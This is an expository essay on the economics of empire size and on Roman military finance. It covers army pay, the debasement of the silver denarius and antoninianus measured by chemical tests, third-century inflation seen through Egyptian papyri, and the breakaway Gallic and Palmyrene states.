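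In *Asia's little divergence*, Sng and Moriguchi (2014) compared Japan with China, expecting officials to be easier to supervise in the smaller country. They found that Japan had higher tax rates and that its rulers provided more public goods. The result matches the theory's prediction, although the two countries differed in many ways besides size.

In the circular empire, poor supervision makes revenue per square mile, r, fall with distance from the capital. If r declined in a straight line from 6 coins at the capital to zero 6,000 miles away, the best radius would drop from 2,000 miles to 1,500, even though the army cost no more than before.

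### What large empires save

Sng deliberately left out the benefits of size, which can be considerable. Doubling a circular empire's radius quadruples its land but only doubles its frontier. At a constant cost per mile of frontier, the larger empire spends half as much on defence for each square mile of land. In the last column of the table, an empire with a radius of less than 1,333 miles cannot pay for its frontier, and above that radius every expansion increases the surplus.

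If the cost of a mile of frontier rises in exact proportion to the empire's radius, the cost of defense per square mile stays the same as the empire grows. A larger empire is cheaper to defend per square mile if the frontier cost rises more slowly than the radius, and more expensive if it rises faster, as in the main version of the model.

Some military costs, such as those of a siege train or an arsenal, do not depend on the length of the frontier and may be much the same for a small state as for a large one. In the circular empire, a fixed cost of 10 million coins a year does not change the best radius of 2,000 miles, but an empire with a radius below about 860 miles can no longer cover its costs. According to Gilpin, guns and professional armies became too expensive for most feudal lords between 900 and 1700, and larger states that could tax trade replaced them. An increase in the cost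 of war can therefore favour large states. But Gilpin also thought that Europe's terrain and its evenly matched states made an empire over the whole continent too expensive.

Size can raise revenue too. Friedman (1977), in *A Theory of the Size and Shape of Nations*, assumed that territory goes to the ruler who can get the most revenue from it after collection costs. In the abstract, which the blog Isegoria reproduces, he predicts that nations will be large where rulers rely on taxing trade and small where they rely on land rent. Where rulers mainly tax labour, he expects closed borders or a culturally uniform population, because both make it harder for workers to leave.

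A ruler who taxes trade earns more by controlling a whole route than several rulers earn by dividing it. If a route carries 100 cargoes a year when it is free and loses one for every coin of toll, a single ruler does best by charging 50 coins per cargo, which brings in 2,500. If nine rulers each control a stretch and set their tolls separately, each ends up charging 10, only 10 cargoes make the journey, and the rulers together earn 900. Land cannot move to avoid a charge, so a ruler who lives on rent does not gain in this way from a larger state. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, argue that the advantage of size in trade weakens with time. In their model, countries first respond to cheaper transport by growing, which removes borders that hamper trade, but later they make borders cheaper to cross instead.

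In *On the Number and Size of Nations*, Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore weigh economies of scale against the difficulty of governing people who want different things. They conclude that democratisation leads to secessions, which fits the secession of the Soviet republics after the elections of 1990. An autocrat can ignore many of his subjects' wishes, but he may then have to pay for more garrisons.

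Modern defence budgets do not show clearly whether large countries can defend themselves at a lower cost per head. Friedman, reviewing a later book by Alesina and Spolaore for the Independent Institute, noted that their figures showed no statistically significant fall in defence costs per head as countries got larger. He added that this was a poor test, because a country that can buy security cheaply may choose to buy more of it. Alliances also complicate the comparison, since a small state may rely on a larger one for protection.

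Accounts for individual provinces would be better evidence. A historian would need to know what each province sent to the treasury, what its garrison cost, how far it lay from the main sources of revenue and how strong the nearest enemy was. A remote frontier may be expensive because of a powerful neighbour rather than its distance. The historian would also need to compare the whole army's cost before and after a conquest, since a new province can let the ruler withdraw troops from the old frontier. Few empires left records this complete. Many empires probably gained from growth at first and lost from it later, but the turning point would have depended on their roads, rivers and neighbours, so there is no general limit to an empire's size.

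### Why rulers might expand too far

A ruler who watches his total revenue may not notice that his empire has grown past the size that yields the largest surplus. When the circular empire's radius grows from 2,000 miles to 2,500, its revenue rises by 56 per cent but its surplus falls by 22 per cent. The new provinces pay taxes, but the accounts may record the added expense of holding them as general army spending.

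Plunder makes conquest more tempting. Econlib's *State Formation* (2011) describes empires that pay their troops by looting new territory and get into trouble when nothing is left to loot. If the army seizes 10 coins from each new square mile between 2,000 and 2,500 miles out, it brings home about 71 million, enough to cover the lost surplus of 5.5 million a year for nearly thirteen years. The ruler may die before the losses exceed the plunder. The Romans seized the Macedonian royal treasury in 167 BC and stopped levying direct tax on their own citizens in Italy. But running out of plunder need not end an empire quickly, since the Roman Empire lasted for centuries after its main conquests.

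Rulers also expand to keep land away from their rivals. In Boulding's terms, a province that one state gives up may add to its rival's strength at home and so push the border further back. It can therefore make sense to keep a province that loses money if giving it up would make the remaining frontier even more expensive. Pollock, in *Optimal size of nations and organizations*, compares this kind of competition to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state grows larger than would be best if all could agree to stay small. Tainter thought that evenly matched states could be stuck in such a competition for centuries, because any state that cut its spending risked conquest by a neighbour.

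## How did Rome pay its soldiers and cheapen its silver coin?

Rome had conquered most of its richest provinces by the time Augustus, the first emperor, died in AD 14. Later emperors seldom captured a treasury like Macedonia's, but they had to pay a permanent army every year. They paid it largely in denarii, the standard silver coins, which were almost pure in Augustus's time. By 270, coins with the same total face value contained roughly a hundredth as much silver.

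### What the army cost

Hopkins put the army of the early first century at about 300,000 men. Half were legionaries, who were Roman citizens, and half were auxiliaries, who came mostly from the provinces. In the essay that Jongman discusses, Hopkins estimated that Rome spent 160 million sestertii a year on the legionaries and their officers, 133 million on the auxiliaries, 67 million on retirement bounties, and 85 million on the troops in Rome, equipment, transport and the fleet. The total is 445 million, which he thought could be off by 50 million either way. Military spending was therefore between 48 and 60 per cent of the state budget, which he estimated at about 820 million.

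The bounties were expensive because each retiring legionary received 12,000 sestertii, more than thirteen years' pay. Hopkins calculated that in a force of 150,000, about 8,200 men a year would live to collect after sixteen years' service, but only 4,400 after twenty-five. The emperors could therefore nearly halve the bill by lengthening service.

The army later grew, and its pay rose. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, gives about 255,000 men in AD 23 and 383,000 in the second century, and puts military spending at about 75 per cent of the budget. In *Money and Government in the Roman Empire* (1994), the historian Richard Duncan-Jones estimated that around AD 150 the state spent 643 to 704 million sestertii on the army and 189 to 279 million on civilian salaries, handouts, buildings and gifts, which puts the army's share between 70 and 79 per cent.

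No Roman budget survives, and the estimates of civil spending are the least reliable part of these sums. Jongman suggests that the state may have spent more on civil items than Hopkins allowed. The army's share around AD 150 would be as low as 60 per cent only if civil spending came to at least 430 million, more than one and a half times Duncan-Jones's highest figure. A range of 60 to 80 per cent for the army's share is therefore reasonable.

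### Pay and its disputed rises

A first-century legionary earned 225 denarii (900 sestertii) a year, paid in three equal instalments, and had to cover some of his own expenses from this pay. Ancient writers give reliable figures only for this period, according to M. A. Speidel's *Roman army pay scales revisited*. Historians reconstruct later rates from reports that an emperor raised pay. The table gives the rates in Speidel's model, first published in 1992.

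| Emperor | Legionary's pay, denarii a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Augustus | 225 | Figure in ancient writers |
| Domitian, about 84 | 300 | Suetonius reports a fourth instalment |
| Septimius Severus, about 197 | 600 | Ancient writers mention a rise but not its size |
| Caracalla, about 212 | 900 | Herodian reports a rise of half |
| Maximinus, about 235 | 1,800 | Herodian reports a doubling |

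Severus's pay rate matters most, because the two later ones are multiples of it. Other historians have put it between 400 and 500 denarii. Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, wrote that Caracalla's pay rise cost 70 million a year, apparently in denarii. Divided among 383,000 men, that is about 180 denarii each, well short of the 300 for a legionary in Speidel's model. The lower estimates of Severus's rate fit Dio's figure better, unless he was wrong or many soldiers received much less than the legionaries.

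Richard Alston rejected Speidel's model in 1994, mainly over auxiliary pay. Speidel holds that auxiliary infantry earned five-sixths of a legionary's pay. Pay records from Egypt list instalments of about 248 and 297 drachmae, and he treats a drachma as equal to a sestertius. On his reading, army clerks had already deducted 1 per cent from full instalments of 250 for an auxiliary and 300 for a legionary. Alston replied that nobody can tell what the clerks deducted, so the records cannot establish a pay scale. He suggested that legionary and auxiliary infantry earned the same, and that legionary cavalry earned the same as the regular cavalry regiments.

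Speidel cites a receipt from AD 38, found in Switzerland, which shows a cavalryman in a mixed auxiliary unit receiving an instalment of 75 denarii. He also cites a speech in which the emperor Hadrian told troops in Africa that horsemen in such units earned less than those in cavalry regiments. The speech is good evidence that rank affected pay, but it does not prove that auxiliary infantry earned five-sixths of a legionary's pay. Earlier scholars had proposed ratios as low as one-third. In Hopkins's budget, using one-third instead of five-sixths lowers the army's cost from 445 million sestertii to about 365 million, while equal pay raises it to about 472 million.

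### Donatives and usurpers

Soldiers also expected a donative, a cash gift from the emperor, especially when a new one took power. Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus came to power peacefully in 161, but still promised 20,000 sestertii, about five years' pay, to each man of the praetorian guard, the emperor's troops in Rome. They promised other soldiers proportionate sums. In 193 the guard murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold its support to Didius Julianus for 25,000 sestertii a man. Severus marched on Rome and overthrew Julianus within about nine weeks.

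Accession gifts to soldiers cost more per year when reigns were short. The five emperors from Nerva to Marcus Aurelius reigned for about seventeen years on average. If each had given every soldier a year's pay on his accession, the gifts would have added about 6 per cent to the wage bill over the period. Between 235 and 284 Rome recognised more than twenty emperors, about one every two and a half years, and gifts of the same size would have added about 40 per cent.

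Those figures exclude failed usurpers. A general who claimed the throne had to reward his army before he controlled the empire's taxes, and the reigning emperor had reason to match the offer. If the usurper lost, the winner might still pay the defeated troops to accept him. Other armies also learned from each successful revolt what they could earn by proclaiming their own commander.

### Why the older silver figures are wrong

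For decades, historians relied on David Walker's 1970s study of over 5,000 silver coins. Walker aimed x-rays at each coin and measured the radiation that came back, which differs for silver and copper. The method measures only a thin layer at the surface, where a debased coin has more silver than inside.

*A Re-evaluation of the Debasement of the Roman Silver Coinage* (Langmuir, 2018) explains why Roman coins can contain more silver at the surface than inside. When an alloy of silver and copper contains less than about 90 per cent silver, some of the copper forms separate grains. Roman mints apparently washed the coins in acid, which dissolved the copper at the surface and made them look like pure silver. Over the following centuries, corrosion removed more copper. Walker scraped the coins before testing them, but corrosion can reach much deeper than he scraped. *Analysis of Roman Silver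 coins, Augustus to the reform of Trajan* describes his figures for silver content as far too high and very variable.

In the study of first-century coins that Langmuir describes, Kevin Butcher and Matthew Ponting avoided the surface metal by drilling a hole about half a millimetre wide in each coin and discarding the first millimetre of metal. They then dissolved the rest of the drilled metal and measured its contents. On nearly pure coins, their results differ from Walker's by about 1 per cent or less. But for the coins that Nero issued after his reform of AD 64, they found an average of 82 per cent silver, whereas Walker had found 93 per cent.

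Langmuir found other large gaps between Walker's results and chemical tests. For Severus's coins of 194 to 196, Walker's average was 66 per cent silver, but Julien Guey's was 51. For 235 to 236 the figures are 49 and 23 per cent, though the second comes from a single coin. Because the error varies so much, historians cannot correct Walker's figures by subtracting a fixed amount. The chemical tests agree much better with each other. Guey's average for 194 to 198 was 48.39 per cent, and a separate study by Haim Gitler and Ponting found 48.38. But their samples are small, since museums rarely let anyone drill or dissolve their coins.

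### From Nero to Caracalla

The weights in the next table come from the University of Oregon's *Fineness of Denarius, 64-192*, except for the first, which is about the usual weight before Nero's reform. The fineness figures come from Butcher and Ponting's *The Denarius in the First Century* up to Trajan, and after that from the chemical results that Langmuir collected. The antoninianus was a new coin, usually thought to have been worth two denarii, and is assumed here to have had the same alloy as the denarius. The last column is the number of denarii divided by a legionary's pay in Speidel's model.

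| Issue | Weight | Fineness | Silver per denarius | Denarii from 1 kg of silver | Change from row above | Legionaries paid for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 64 | 3.7 g | 98% | 3.63 g | 276 | – | 1.2 |
| Nero, from 64 | 3.18 g | 80% | 2.54 g | 393 | +117 | 1.7 |
| Domitian, 82–85 | 3.33 g | 98% | 3.26 g | 306 | −87 | 1.0 |
| Domitian to Trajan, 85–100 | 3.27 g | 90% | 2.94 g | 340 | +34 | 1.1 |
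| Trajan, from 100 | 3.21 g | 80% | 2.57 g | 389 | +49 | 1.3 |
| Marcus Aurelius, 176–179 | 3.26 g | 76% | 2.48 g | 404 | +15 | 1.3 |
| Commodus, 192 | 2.98 g | 66% | 1.97 g | 508 | +104 | 1.7 |
| Severus, 193 | 3.14 g | 72% | 2.26 g | 442 | −66 | 1.5 |
| Severus, 194–196 | 3.07 g | 51% | 1.57 g | 639 | +197 | 2.1 |
| Severus, 196–211 | 3.22 g | 47% | 1.51 g | 661 | +22 | 1.1 |
| Caracalla's antoninianus, 215 | 5.1 g | 47% | 1.20 g | 834 | +173 | 0.9 |

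Nero's reform produced 117 more denarii from each kilogram of silver, enough to pay a legionary for about six months. An emperor gained only from newly struck coins, since he saved no silver by paying out old ones collected as taxes. Melting down ten old denarii, however, gave him enough silver for fourteen new ones. Wood, Ponting and Butcher (2023) conclude in *Mints not Mines* that the mint at Rome normally recalled and reminted old silver between about 64 and 104. By the second century, denarii from before Nero's reform had disappeared from the hoards people buried.

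Emperors sometimes reversed the cuts. At the end of his reign Nero issued many coins at about 90 per cent silver. Otho lowered this to just under 80 per cent in 69, but Domitian briefly restored pure silver. Severus also began with a better coin than Commodus had issued in 192.

Severus then made the largest cut in silver content in the table. His coins of 194 to 196 gave him 197 more denarii per kilogram of silver than those of 193, about two-thirds of a legionary's annual pay at the old rate. In about 197 he raised that pay, which largely cancelled the gain. The rise doubled the number of coins a legionary received but increased the silver in his annual pay by only about 22 per cent, from about 740 g in the late 170s to 910 g.

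Caracalla's antoninianus could cut the silver needed for army pay by about a further fifth, because it weighed 5.1 g and replaced two denarii weighing nearly 6.5 g. Even in this coin, the 900 denarii of pay in Speidel's model would have contained more than a kilogram of silver. Hopkins, using Walker's metal figures, found that Caracalla was the only emperor under whom a legionary earned over 10 per cent more silver than under Augustus. If Severus paid 450 denarii, not 600, and Caracalla made the same proportional increase, a kilogram of silver paid a third more men than the last two rows of the table show, and a legionary's pay in both cases contained slightly less silver than under Augustus.

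### From 238 to 274

Elagabalus stopped issuing the antoninianus in 219, but the emperors Pupienus and Balbinus revived it in 238. It soon replaced the denarius as the main silver coin. The weights and fineness below come from the University of Oregon. The table counts each antoninianus as two denarii and assumes that basic pay stayed at 1,800 denarii.

| Issue | Weight | Fineness | Silver per denarius | Denarii from 1 kg of silver | Change from row above | Legionaries paid for a year |
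|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajan Decius, 250 | 3.97 g | 41% | 0.81 g | 1,230 | – | 0.7 |
| Valerian, 253 | 3.10 g | 22% | 0.34 g | 2,930 | +1,700 | 1.6 |
| Gallienus, 260 | 3.03 g | 18% | 0.27 g | 3,670 | +740 | 2.0 |
| Gallienus, 263–265 | 2.75 g | 13% | 0.18 g | 5,590 | +1,920 | 3.1 |
| Gallienus, 267–268 | 2.69 g | 6% | 0.08 g | 12,400 | +6,810 | 6.9 |
| Claudius II, 269 | 2.60 g | 2% | 0.03 g | 38,500 | +26,100 | 21.4 |
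| Aurelian, 270 | 3.15 g | 2.5% | 0.04 g | 25,400 | −13,100 | 14.1 |
| Aurelian, 274 | 3.88 g | 5% | 0.10 g | 10,300 | −15,100 | 5.7 |

The fall between 250 and 253 may be partly an error. Walker's series ends in 253 with a fineness of 35.5 per cent, so the later figures must come from other studies. If his readings for the 240s were as much too high as those for some earlier coins, the antoninianus had already lost much of its silver before Valerian took power. The low values around 270 are more reliable, because L. H. Cope's chemical analysis found 3.26 per cent silver for 270.

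Kevin Kallmes, in *Imperial Monetary Policy and Social Reaction in Third Century Rome* (2018), puts the silver in a denarius or its equivalent at 2.7 g in 160 and 0.04 g in 274. On those figures, a kilogram of silver yielded 370 denarii in 160, enough to pay 1.2 legionaries for a year. In 274 it yielded 25,000, enough to pay nearly 14, even though the nominal wage had risen sixfold. The 2.7 g figure is probably too high, since it matches the older surface measurements. Cope's few coins from 141 to 161 suggest 2.2 to 2.6 g. The 0.04 g figure fits the coins of 270 better than those Aurelian issued after his currency reform in 274. With these corrections, the silver content fell to about a sixtieth of its earlier level.

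Gallienus and Claudius II got thousands of extra denarii from each kilogram of silver, but they had little silver left to remove. A legionary's nominal pay contained about 490 g of silver in 260, already much less than under Augustus, and only 47 g by 269. Removing the rest would have saved the emperor just those 47 g per legionary, and he would still have had to pay for copper, fuel and labour. Whether soldiers lost by the debasement depended on prices and on the food and clothing they received, and no reliable series for either survives from 235 to 270.

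### Was the army the cause?

The largest cuts usually came during wars. Severus debased the denarius while fighting two rivals for the throne and campaigning in Mesopotamia. This was before he raised army pay, so the immediate reason was probably the cost of the wars and of rewarding his troops. Otho's last coins date from the civil war of 69, and Trajan's cut came a year before he invaded Dacia, north of the Danube. In the 250s and 260s the emperors faced Persians, Goths, Germans and a series of usurpers. They could not borrow and rarely raised taxes, so the mint was one of their few quick sources of money.

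Butcher and Ponting doubt that emperors debased the coinage simply for profit. Several emperors put silver back, which they had no reason to do if they wanted the cheapest coin the public would accept. In the civil wars of 68 and 69, some western mints struck nearly pure denarii while Rome's contained 80 or 90 per cent silver. Vespasian, whom historians used to blame for debasing the coin to pay for those wars, kept the standard he inherited. Butcher and Ponting suggest that emperors wanted the purest coin they could produce without spending more on metal and minting than the coin was worth.

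That is a plausible explanation for the small changes of the first century, although Nero's cut also coincided with the rebuilding of Rome after a great fire. It is less convincing after 193. Severus lowered the fineness from 72 to 51 per cent within about a year, and silver prices or refining costs are unlikely to have risen enough in that time to force the change. Emperors may well have preferred good coins but still debased them when they had an army to pay.

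A shortage of newly mined silver could have added to the pressure. The main mines were in south-western Spain, where raiders from Africa attacked in the 170s. Joseph McConnell and colleagues (2018) found that lead pollution in Greenland ice, much of it from smelting silver ores, fell around the time of the plague of 165 and stayed low for centuries. It is hard to tell from chemical tests on the coins whether the mint was running out of new metal. Wood and colleagues point out that mints melted old coins together and refined silver with lead from elsewhere, so the lead in a coin may not identify the mine.

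The number of coins is another test of whether silver was short. A mint that halves the fineness of its coins can make twice as many of the same weight from the same amount of silver, so it has used more silver only if output more than doubles. Hopkins found that in most regions many more silver coins survive from Severus's reign than from Commodus's. This counts against a severe shortage, but it is weak evidence because hoards are more likely to survive when war prevents their owners from recovering them. A decline in mining also need not have caused an immediate crisis, since the mint could reuse existing silver.

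Plague reduced the number of taxpayers and recruits. The epidemic that began in 165 may have killed a tenth of the empire's people or more, yet from 176 to 179 the mint struck only 15 more denarii per kilogram than it had under Trajan. The epidemic's effect on the coinage was either small or slow. A second epidemic began around 250, just before the steepest debasement, but it overlapped with invasions and civil wars, and its effect cannot be separated from theirs using the coins.

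Mints in different provinces seem to have followed common instructions. Hopkins noted that provincial silver coins lost weight and fineness roughly in line with Rome's, and sometimes earlier, though he relied on Walker's measurements. Philip Tyler argued that after 260 the mint at Rome struck better coins for the East than for the West. More recent measurements by Cathy King and Peter Northover of coins from Rome, Milan and Cyzicus, in modern Turkey, fit a single falling standard better. Cheating by local mint officials or local shortages of silver would have produced larger differences between mints. A common standard suggests that the emperor's government chose to debase the coins, though the reason could have been army costs, scarce silver or both.

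The denarius had lost about half its silver by 196, when the empire was still whole, so lost provinces cannot have started the debasement, though they could have sped it up. In 260 the Persians captured Valerian, and soon afterwards a rebel emperor controlled Gaul, Britain and Spain. Gallienus lost the taxes of those provinces and the Spanish mines, but he still had to defend Italy and the Danube. Over the next eight years he cut the silver content of the antoninianus from 18 to 6 per cent.

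## Did debasement cause inflation and break up the Roman Empire?

Between 160 and 270 the denarius lost all but about a sixtieth of its silver. If Romans had valued their coins purely as metal, prices should have risen about sixtyfold. Kallmes, in *Imperial Monetary Policy and Social Reaction in Third Century Rome*, estimates that prices rose only two- or threefold between 160 and 274, as the coinage lost 50 to 70 per cent of its purchasing power. In 274 the emperor Aurelian put a little silver back into the coin, but it still lost at least 90 per cent of its remaining purchasing power by 301.

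This timing does not fit well with the theory that debased coin broke up the empire. Large parts of it broke away around 260, and Aurelian had recovered most of them by the time prices rose sharply. Two centuries later, the western half fell apart while its government was minting excellent gold coins.

### Prices in Egypt

Almost all the price evidence comes from Egypt, where the dry climate preserved thousands of contracts, receipts and farm accounts on papyrus. In the 1990s the historian Dominic Rathbone collected the surviving prices and found that they were stable from about the 70s to the 160s, and again from the 190s to the early 270s at roughly twice the earlier level. An artaba of wheat (about 39 litres) cost around 8 drachmas before 165 and around 17 over the following eighty years. Around 274, prices rose tenfold or more.

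Kelly (2021), in *Third-Century Price Inflation Reassessed*, tested whether prices stayed flat after 190. From a database of 18,962 documents, he compiled prices for wheat, barley, wine and donkeys, and eight other series, including wages, rents and slave prices. He left out anything he could not date to within a fifty-year span, and he stopped at 270 so that the later jump would not distort the trend. When a document gave several prices for the same good in one year, he used the median. He then fitted a cubic curve to each series because a cubic can bend twice, and in the accepted account prices started to rise around 160 and levelled off around 190.

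The table shows how fast prices rose along his curves, in per cent a year.

| Good | 50–160 | 160–190 | 190–270 | Number of prices after 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 27 |
| Barley | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Wine | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 40 |
| Donkeys | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14 |
| All four combined | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 91 |

Wheat stayed flat after 190, as Rathbone had found, but the other eleven series all rose. At 1.1 per cent a year, prices multiply by 2.4 in eighty years. Kelly thinks wheat differed because the state interfered with it. Officials usually bought wheat at a customary eight drachmas, even around 200, when private buyers paid 10 to 20. Private wheat prices also tended to move in steps of four drachmas, whereas people haggled over wine and barley down to small fractions of a drachma.

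Kelly fits a smooth curve to wheat prices, which is a poor way to describe a sudden jump. The curve rises by only about 23 per cent between 160 and 190, although prices roughly doubled at about that time, so the method could have spread part of an earlier jump into the third century. Kelly guarded against this by fitting straight lines to the prices after 190 alone, and everything except wheat still rose, at similar rates. His conclusion is probably right, though the evidence is limited, with only ten barley prices and the prices of fourteen donkeys of varying age and health. Even on his figures, prices rose far less than the loss of silver would suggest.

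Egypt is also an imperfect guide to the rest of the empire. It had its own coin, the tetradrachm of four drachmas, which officially equalled a denarius but circulated only there. The tetradrachm contained little silver to begin with, and Butcher, in *Debasement and the decline of Rome*, notes that changes to it did not parallel those to the imperial coinage. A steep fall in the denarius's value elsewhere might still have affected Egypt, because traders could have exchanged devalued denarii for tetradrachms at the official rate and used the tetradrachms to buy Egyptian goods, though officials may have limited such exchanges.

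The price of gold offers a partial check. Cassius Dio implies that in the 220s the aureus, the standard gold coin, was worth 25 denarii. An Italian inscription, probably of the third century, awards one gold coin to senior administrators and 25 denarii to the rank below them, so by then the gold coin was probably worth more than the official rate of 25 denarii, or at least carried more prestige. In 301 the government valued a pound of gold at 72,000 denarii. In Dio's day, at 50 aurei to the pound, it had been worth 1,250 denarii, so gold had become nearly sixty times as expensive. These figures do not show whether most of the rise came before or after 274.

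Butcher found hardly any ancient complaints of rapid inflation between 215 and 260, and he suspects that modern historians read their own experience into the period. Several writers in the 1920s and 1930s compared the antoninianus to the German paper mark, which had become worthless by 1923. One of them, Walther Giesecke, compared the 7,000 people who reportedly died when Rome's mint workers revolted under Aurelian with the 20,000 Germans who had been printing banknotes.

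### Metal or trust?

The Egyptian evidence shows that prices did not rise most steeply in the 250s and 260s, and did not fall when Aurelian issued a slightly better coin. Both should have happened if a coin is worth its metal, because prices should then rise soon after each debasement and roughly in proportion to it.

Haklai-Rotenberg (2011), in *Aurelian’s Monetary Reform*, offers another explanation. She distinguishes a coin's metallic value, which is what its metal would fetch, from its official value, which the government declares, and its exchange value, which is what it buys in the market. In her model:

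metallic value ≤ exchange value ≤ official value

A coin's exchange value lay between the value of its metal and its official value, because nobody would spend a coin for less than its metal was worth, and the government gained nothing by setting the official value below what people would give for it. Public trust, which ranges from 0 to 1, determines where the exchange value falls between these limits. At 1, people accept the coin at its official value, however little silver it contains, and at 0 they accept it only as metal. Suppose a coin has an official value of 100 and contains metal worth 4. If people trust it completely and then lose all trust, prices rise 25-fold as the effect of a century of debasement reaches them all at once.

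On this account, people kept trusting the coin as long as the government took it back at the value it was issued at. Aurelian changed the official values in 274, which Haklai-Rotenberg believes had not happened since Augustus. After that, people had no reason to expect him or his successors to keep to any rate. Colin Elliott and Kallmes have defended other versions of the idea that the coin passed largely at face value before 274. Kallmes thinks this was most true of people who used coins for everyday purchases and had less interest in saving them.

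The metal in coins clearly mattered to savers, who usually hoarded older and finer ones. It may also have mattered to bankers. In 260, bankers in Oxyrhynchus, Egypt, closed their banks to avoid taking the emperors' new coins, and the district governor ordered them to reopen and accept everything except counterfeits. But the emperors were Macrianus and Quietus, two usurpers whom rival armies defeated the following year. Their coins had about as much silver as earlier ones, so the bankers may have been more worried about who would be in power the next year. However, this would not explain the earlier refusals that the governor's order mentions.

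The trust account's weak point is that no surviving document records what Aurelian did to the coins' official values. Most of his mints put the mark XXI, or an equivalent, on the new coins. Many scholars once read this as a statement of value, but most now think it means one part silver to twenty of copper, because later coins marked XI contain about 10 per cent silver. The only literary account is by Zosimus, who wrote more than two hundred years later that Aurelian issued new silver and had people hand over the bad coin. Haklai-Rotenberg infers that Aurelian raised the value of both old and new coins, since he would otherwise have paid for the extra silver and gained nothing. Sylviane Estiot has argued instead that he halved the value of the old coins.

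If Aurelian did raise the values, prices could have jumped without any loss of trust. Suppose a jar of oil cost one coin, officially worth two denarii. If the emperor declared the same coin worth twenty, the seller could still ask for one coin, and the price in denarii would have risen tenfold. The theory that lost trust drove up prices is also hard to test, because the main evidence for the lost trust is the rise in prices itself.

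A rough calculation supports Haklai-Rotenberg's idea that people went back to valuing coins by their metal content. Egyptian prices had risen two- or threefold between 160 and 270, so a further tenfold jump left them at 20 to 30 times their old level. Aurelian's reformed coin, counted as two denarii, contained between a twenty-third and a twenty-seventh of the silver in two denarii around 160. The two ranges agree well, but the calculation compares Egyptian prices with the silver in imperial coins and assumes that the coin's official value had not changed. If the match is real, the long debasement explains how far prices eventually rose, and Aurelian's reform explains the timing.

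Prices also depend on how many coins people have to spend. Temin (2009) uses this in *Price Behaviour in the Roman Empire* to explain the earlier rise, after the plague that began in 165. The disease killed people but left their coins, so the survivors each had more money to spend on a smaller harvest. If output fell by 20 to 30 per cent and people spent the same number of coins, prices would have risen by 25 to 43 per cent. That is well short of doubling, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the debasement of the tetradrachm in 176 or 177.

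Temin also suggests that inflation and political disorder made each other worse. Rivals for the throne debased the coin because they needed cash, and inflation reduced the value of any tax fixed in money. The point about rivals is convincing, but the effect on taxes cannot explain much before 274 if Egypt is at all representative. Inflation there was 1 per cent a year, a minor problem compared with invasion and civil war.

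### The Gallic and Palmyrene states

In 260 the Persian king Shapur captured the emperor Valerian near Edessa, now in south-eastern Turkey. Valerian's son Gallienus then had to defend the whole empire, and he could not be on the Rhine, the Danube and the Euphrates at once. Germanic raiders had reached Italy. According to an inscription on an altar from Augsburg, provincial troops, with help from local people, defeated one band on its way home and freed thousands of Italian captives.

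On the Rhine, a general named Postumus won a similar victory and let his soldiers keep the plunder. Officials acting for Gallienus's young son, who was in Cologne, demanded it back. The soldiers proclaimed Postumus emperor, besieged the city and killed the boy. Gaul, Britain and Spain accepted Postumus, who stayed to defend the Rhine and did not march on Rome. The quarrel began over plunder from a single battle, and there is no sign that anyone rebelled because the coin was bad.

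The provinces that followed Postumus had good reason to, because their taxes now paid for an army under an emperor who lived nearby and had no other frontier to defend. Postumus went on issuing antoniniani, at first with more silver than those of Gallienus. His successors debased them until they contained almost no silver by the early 270s, so breaking with Rome did not spare Gaul from debased coin.

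In the East, Odaenathus, the ruler of the desert trading city of Palmyra, drove back the Persians and defeated Quietus. Gallienus could not spare an army for the region, so he recognised Odaenathus as its commander. Odaenathus remained loyal until his murder around 267. His widow Zenobia then governed in the name of their son Vaballathus, and in 270 her troops occupied Egypt. For a time, eastern mints struck coins with portraits of both Vaballathus and Aurelian, as if they were colleagues. Vaballathus took the full imperial title only in 272, when Aurelian was already marching east.

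Each breakaway state grew up around an army that could protect its region when the emperor could not. A shortage of money may well have been one reason Gallienus had too few troops, but by then most of the empire's enemies were attacking at the same time, and even a full treasury probably could not have paid for enough troops to defend every frontier. The loss of the western taxes then sped up the debasement.

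### Why the empire reunited with its worst coin

Aurelian became emperor in 270, when the antoninianus contained 2 or 3 per cent silver. Within two years he had driven the Vandals from the Danube and two other Germanic peoples from Italy. He defeated Zenobia's forces at Antioch and Emesa in 272. In 274 he beat Tetricus, the last of the Gallic emperors, and took the title "restorer of the world".

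He could do this partly because people still accepted the debased coin, so debasement succeeded as a way to pay for a few years of war. If Egyptian prices are any guide, a copper coin whose metal was nearly worthless bought almost as much in 272 as it had twenty years earlier, and Aurelian could produce it in enormous numbers. According to *Monetary system*, part of an online catalogue of Roman coins, seven mints with 33 workshops were operating when he came to power, and Italian mints had been melting down old bronze sestertii for the metal. Soldiers also received food and clothing, and probably gold on special occasions.

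Politics also helped Aurelian reunite the empire. The Gallic rulers had always called themselves Roman emperors and kept Roman law, offices and coin types, so their provinces had little to change when he took over. Five men had held the Gallic throne in fourteen years. Postumus's own troops killed him in 269 after he refused to let them sack Mainz, and Spain returned to Rome soon afterwards. Shapur, Rome's most dangerous enemy, died in the early 270s.

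Aurelian gave up Dacia, which Trajan had conquered, and moved its garrison back across the Danube. This shortened the frontier and freed troops for other wars.

### Taxes in kind, the price edict and the solidus

The reunited empire suffered far worse inflation than the divided one. Diocletian, who ruled from 284 to 305, dealt with it partly by relying less on coin. Earlier emperors had often requisitioned grain and clothing for the army. Diocletian turned these requisitions into a regular tax, based on a count of land and people, and set the amount each year according to the government's needs. An edict of 297 listed how much Egyptians owed for each type of land.

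A tax of a hundred sacks of wheat still feeds the same number of soldiers when prices double. But grain is heavy and spoils, and officials must move it from farms to the soldiers. Taxes in coin never disappeared, but the army's food no longer depended on what the coin would buy.

Diocletian also tried several times to repair the coinage. From about 294 he issued good silver coins at 96 to the pound, as Nero had done, but too few to replace the debased ones. In 301 he raised the official value of some coins. Haklai-Rotenberg argues that every such change led people to expect another.

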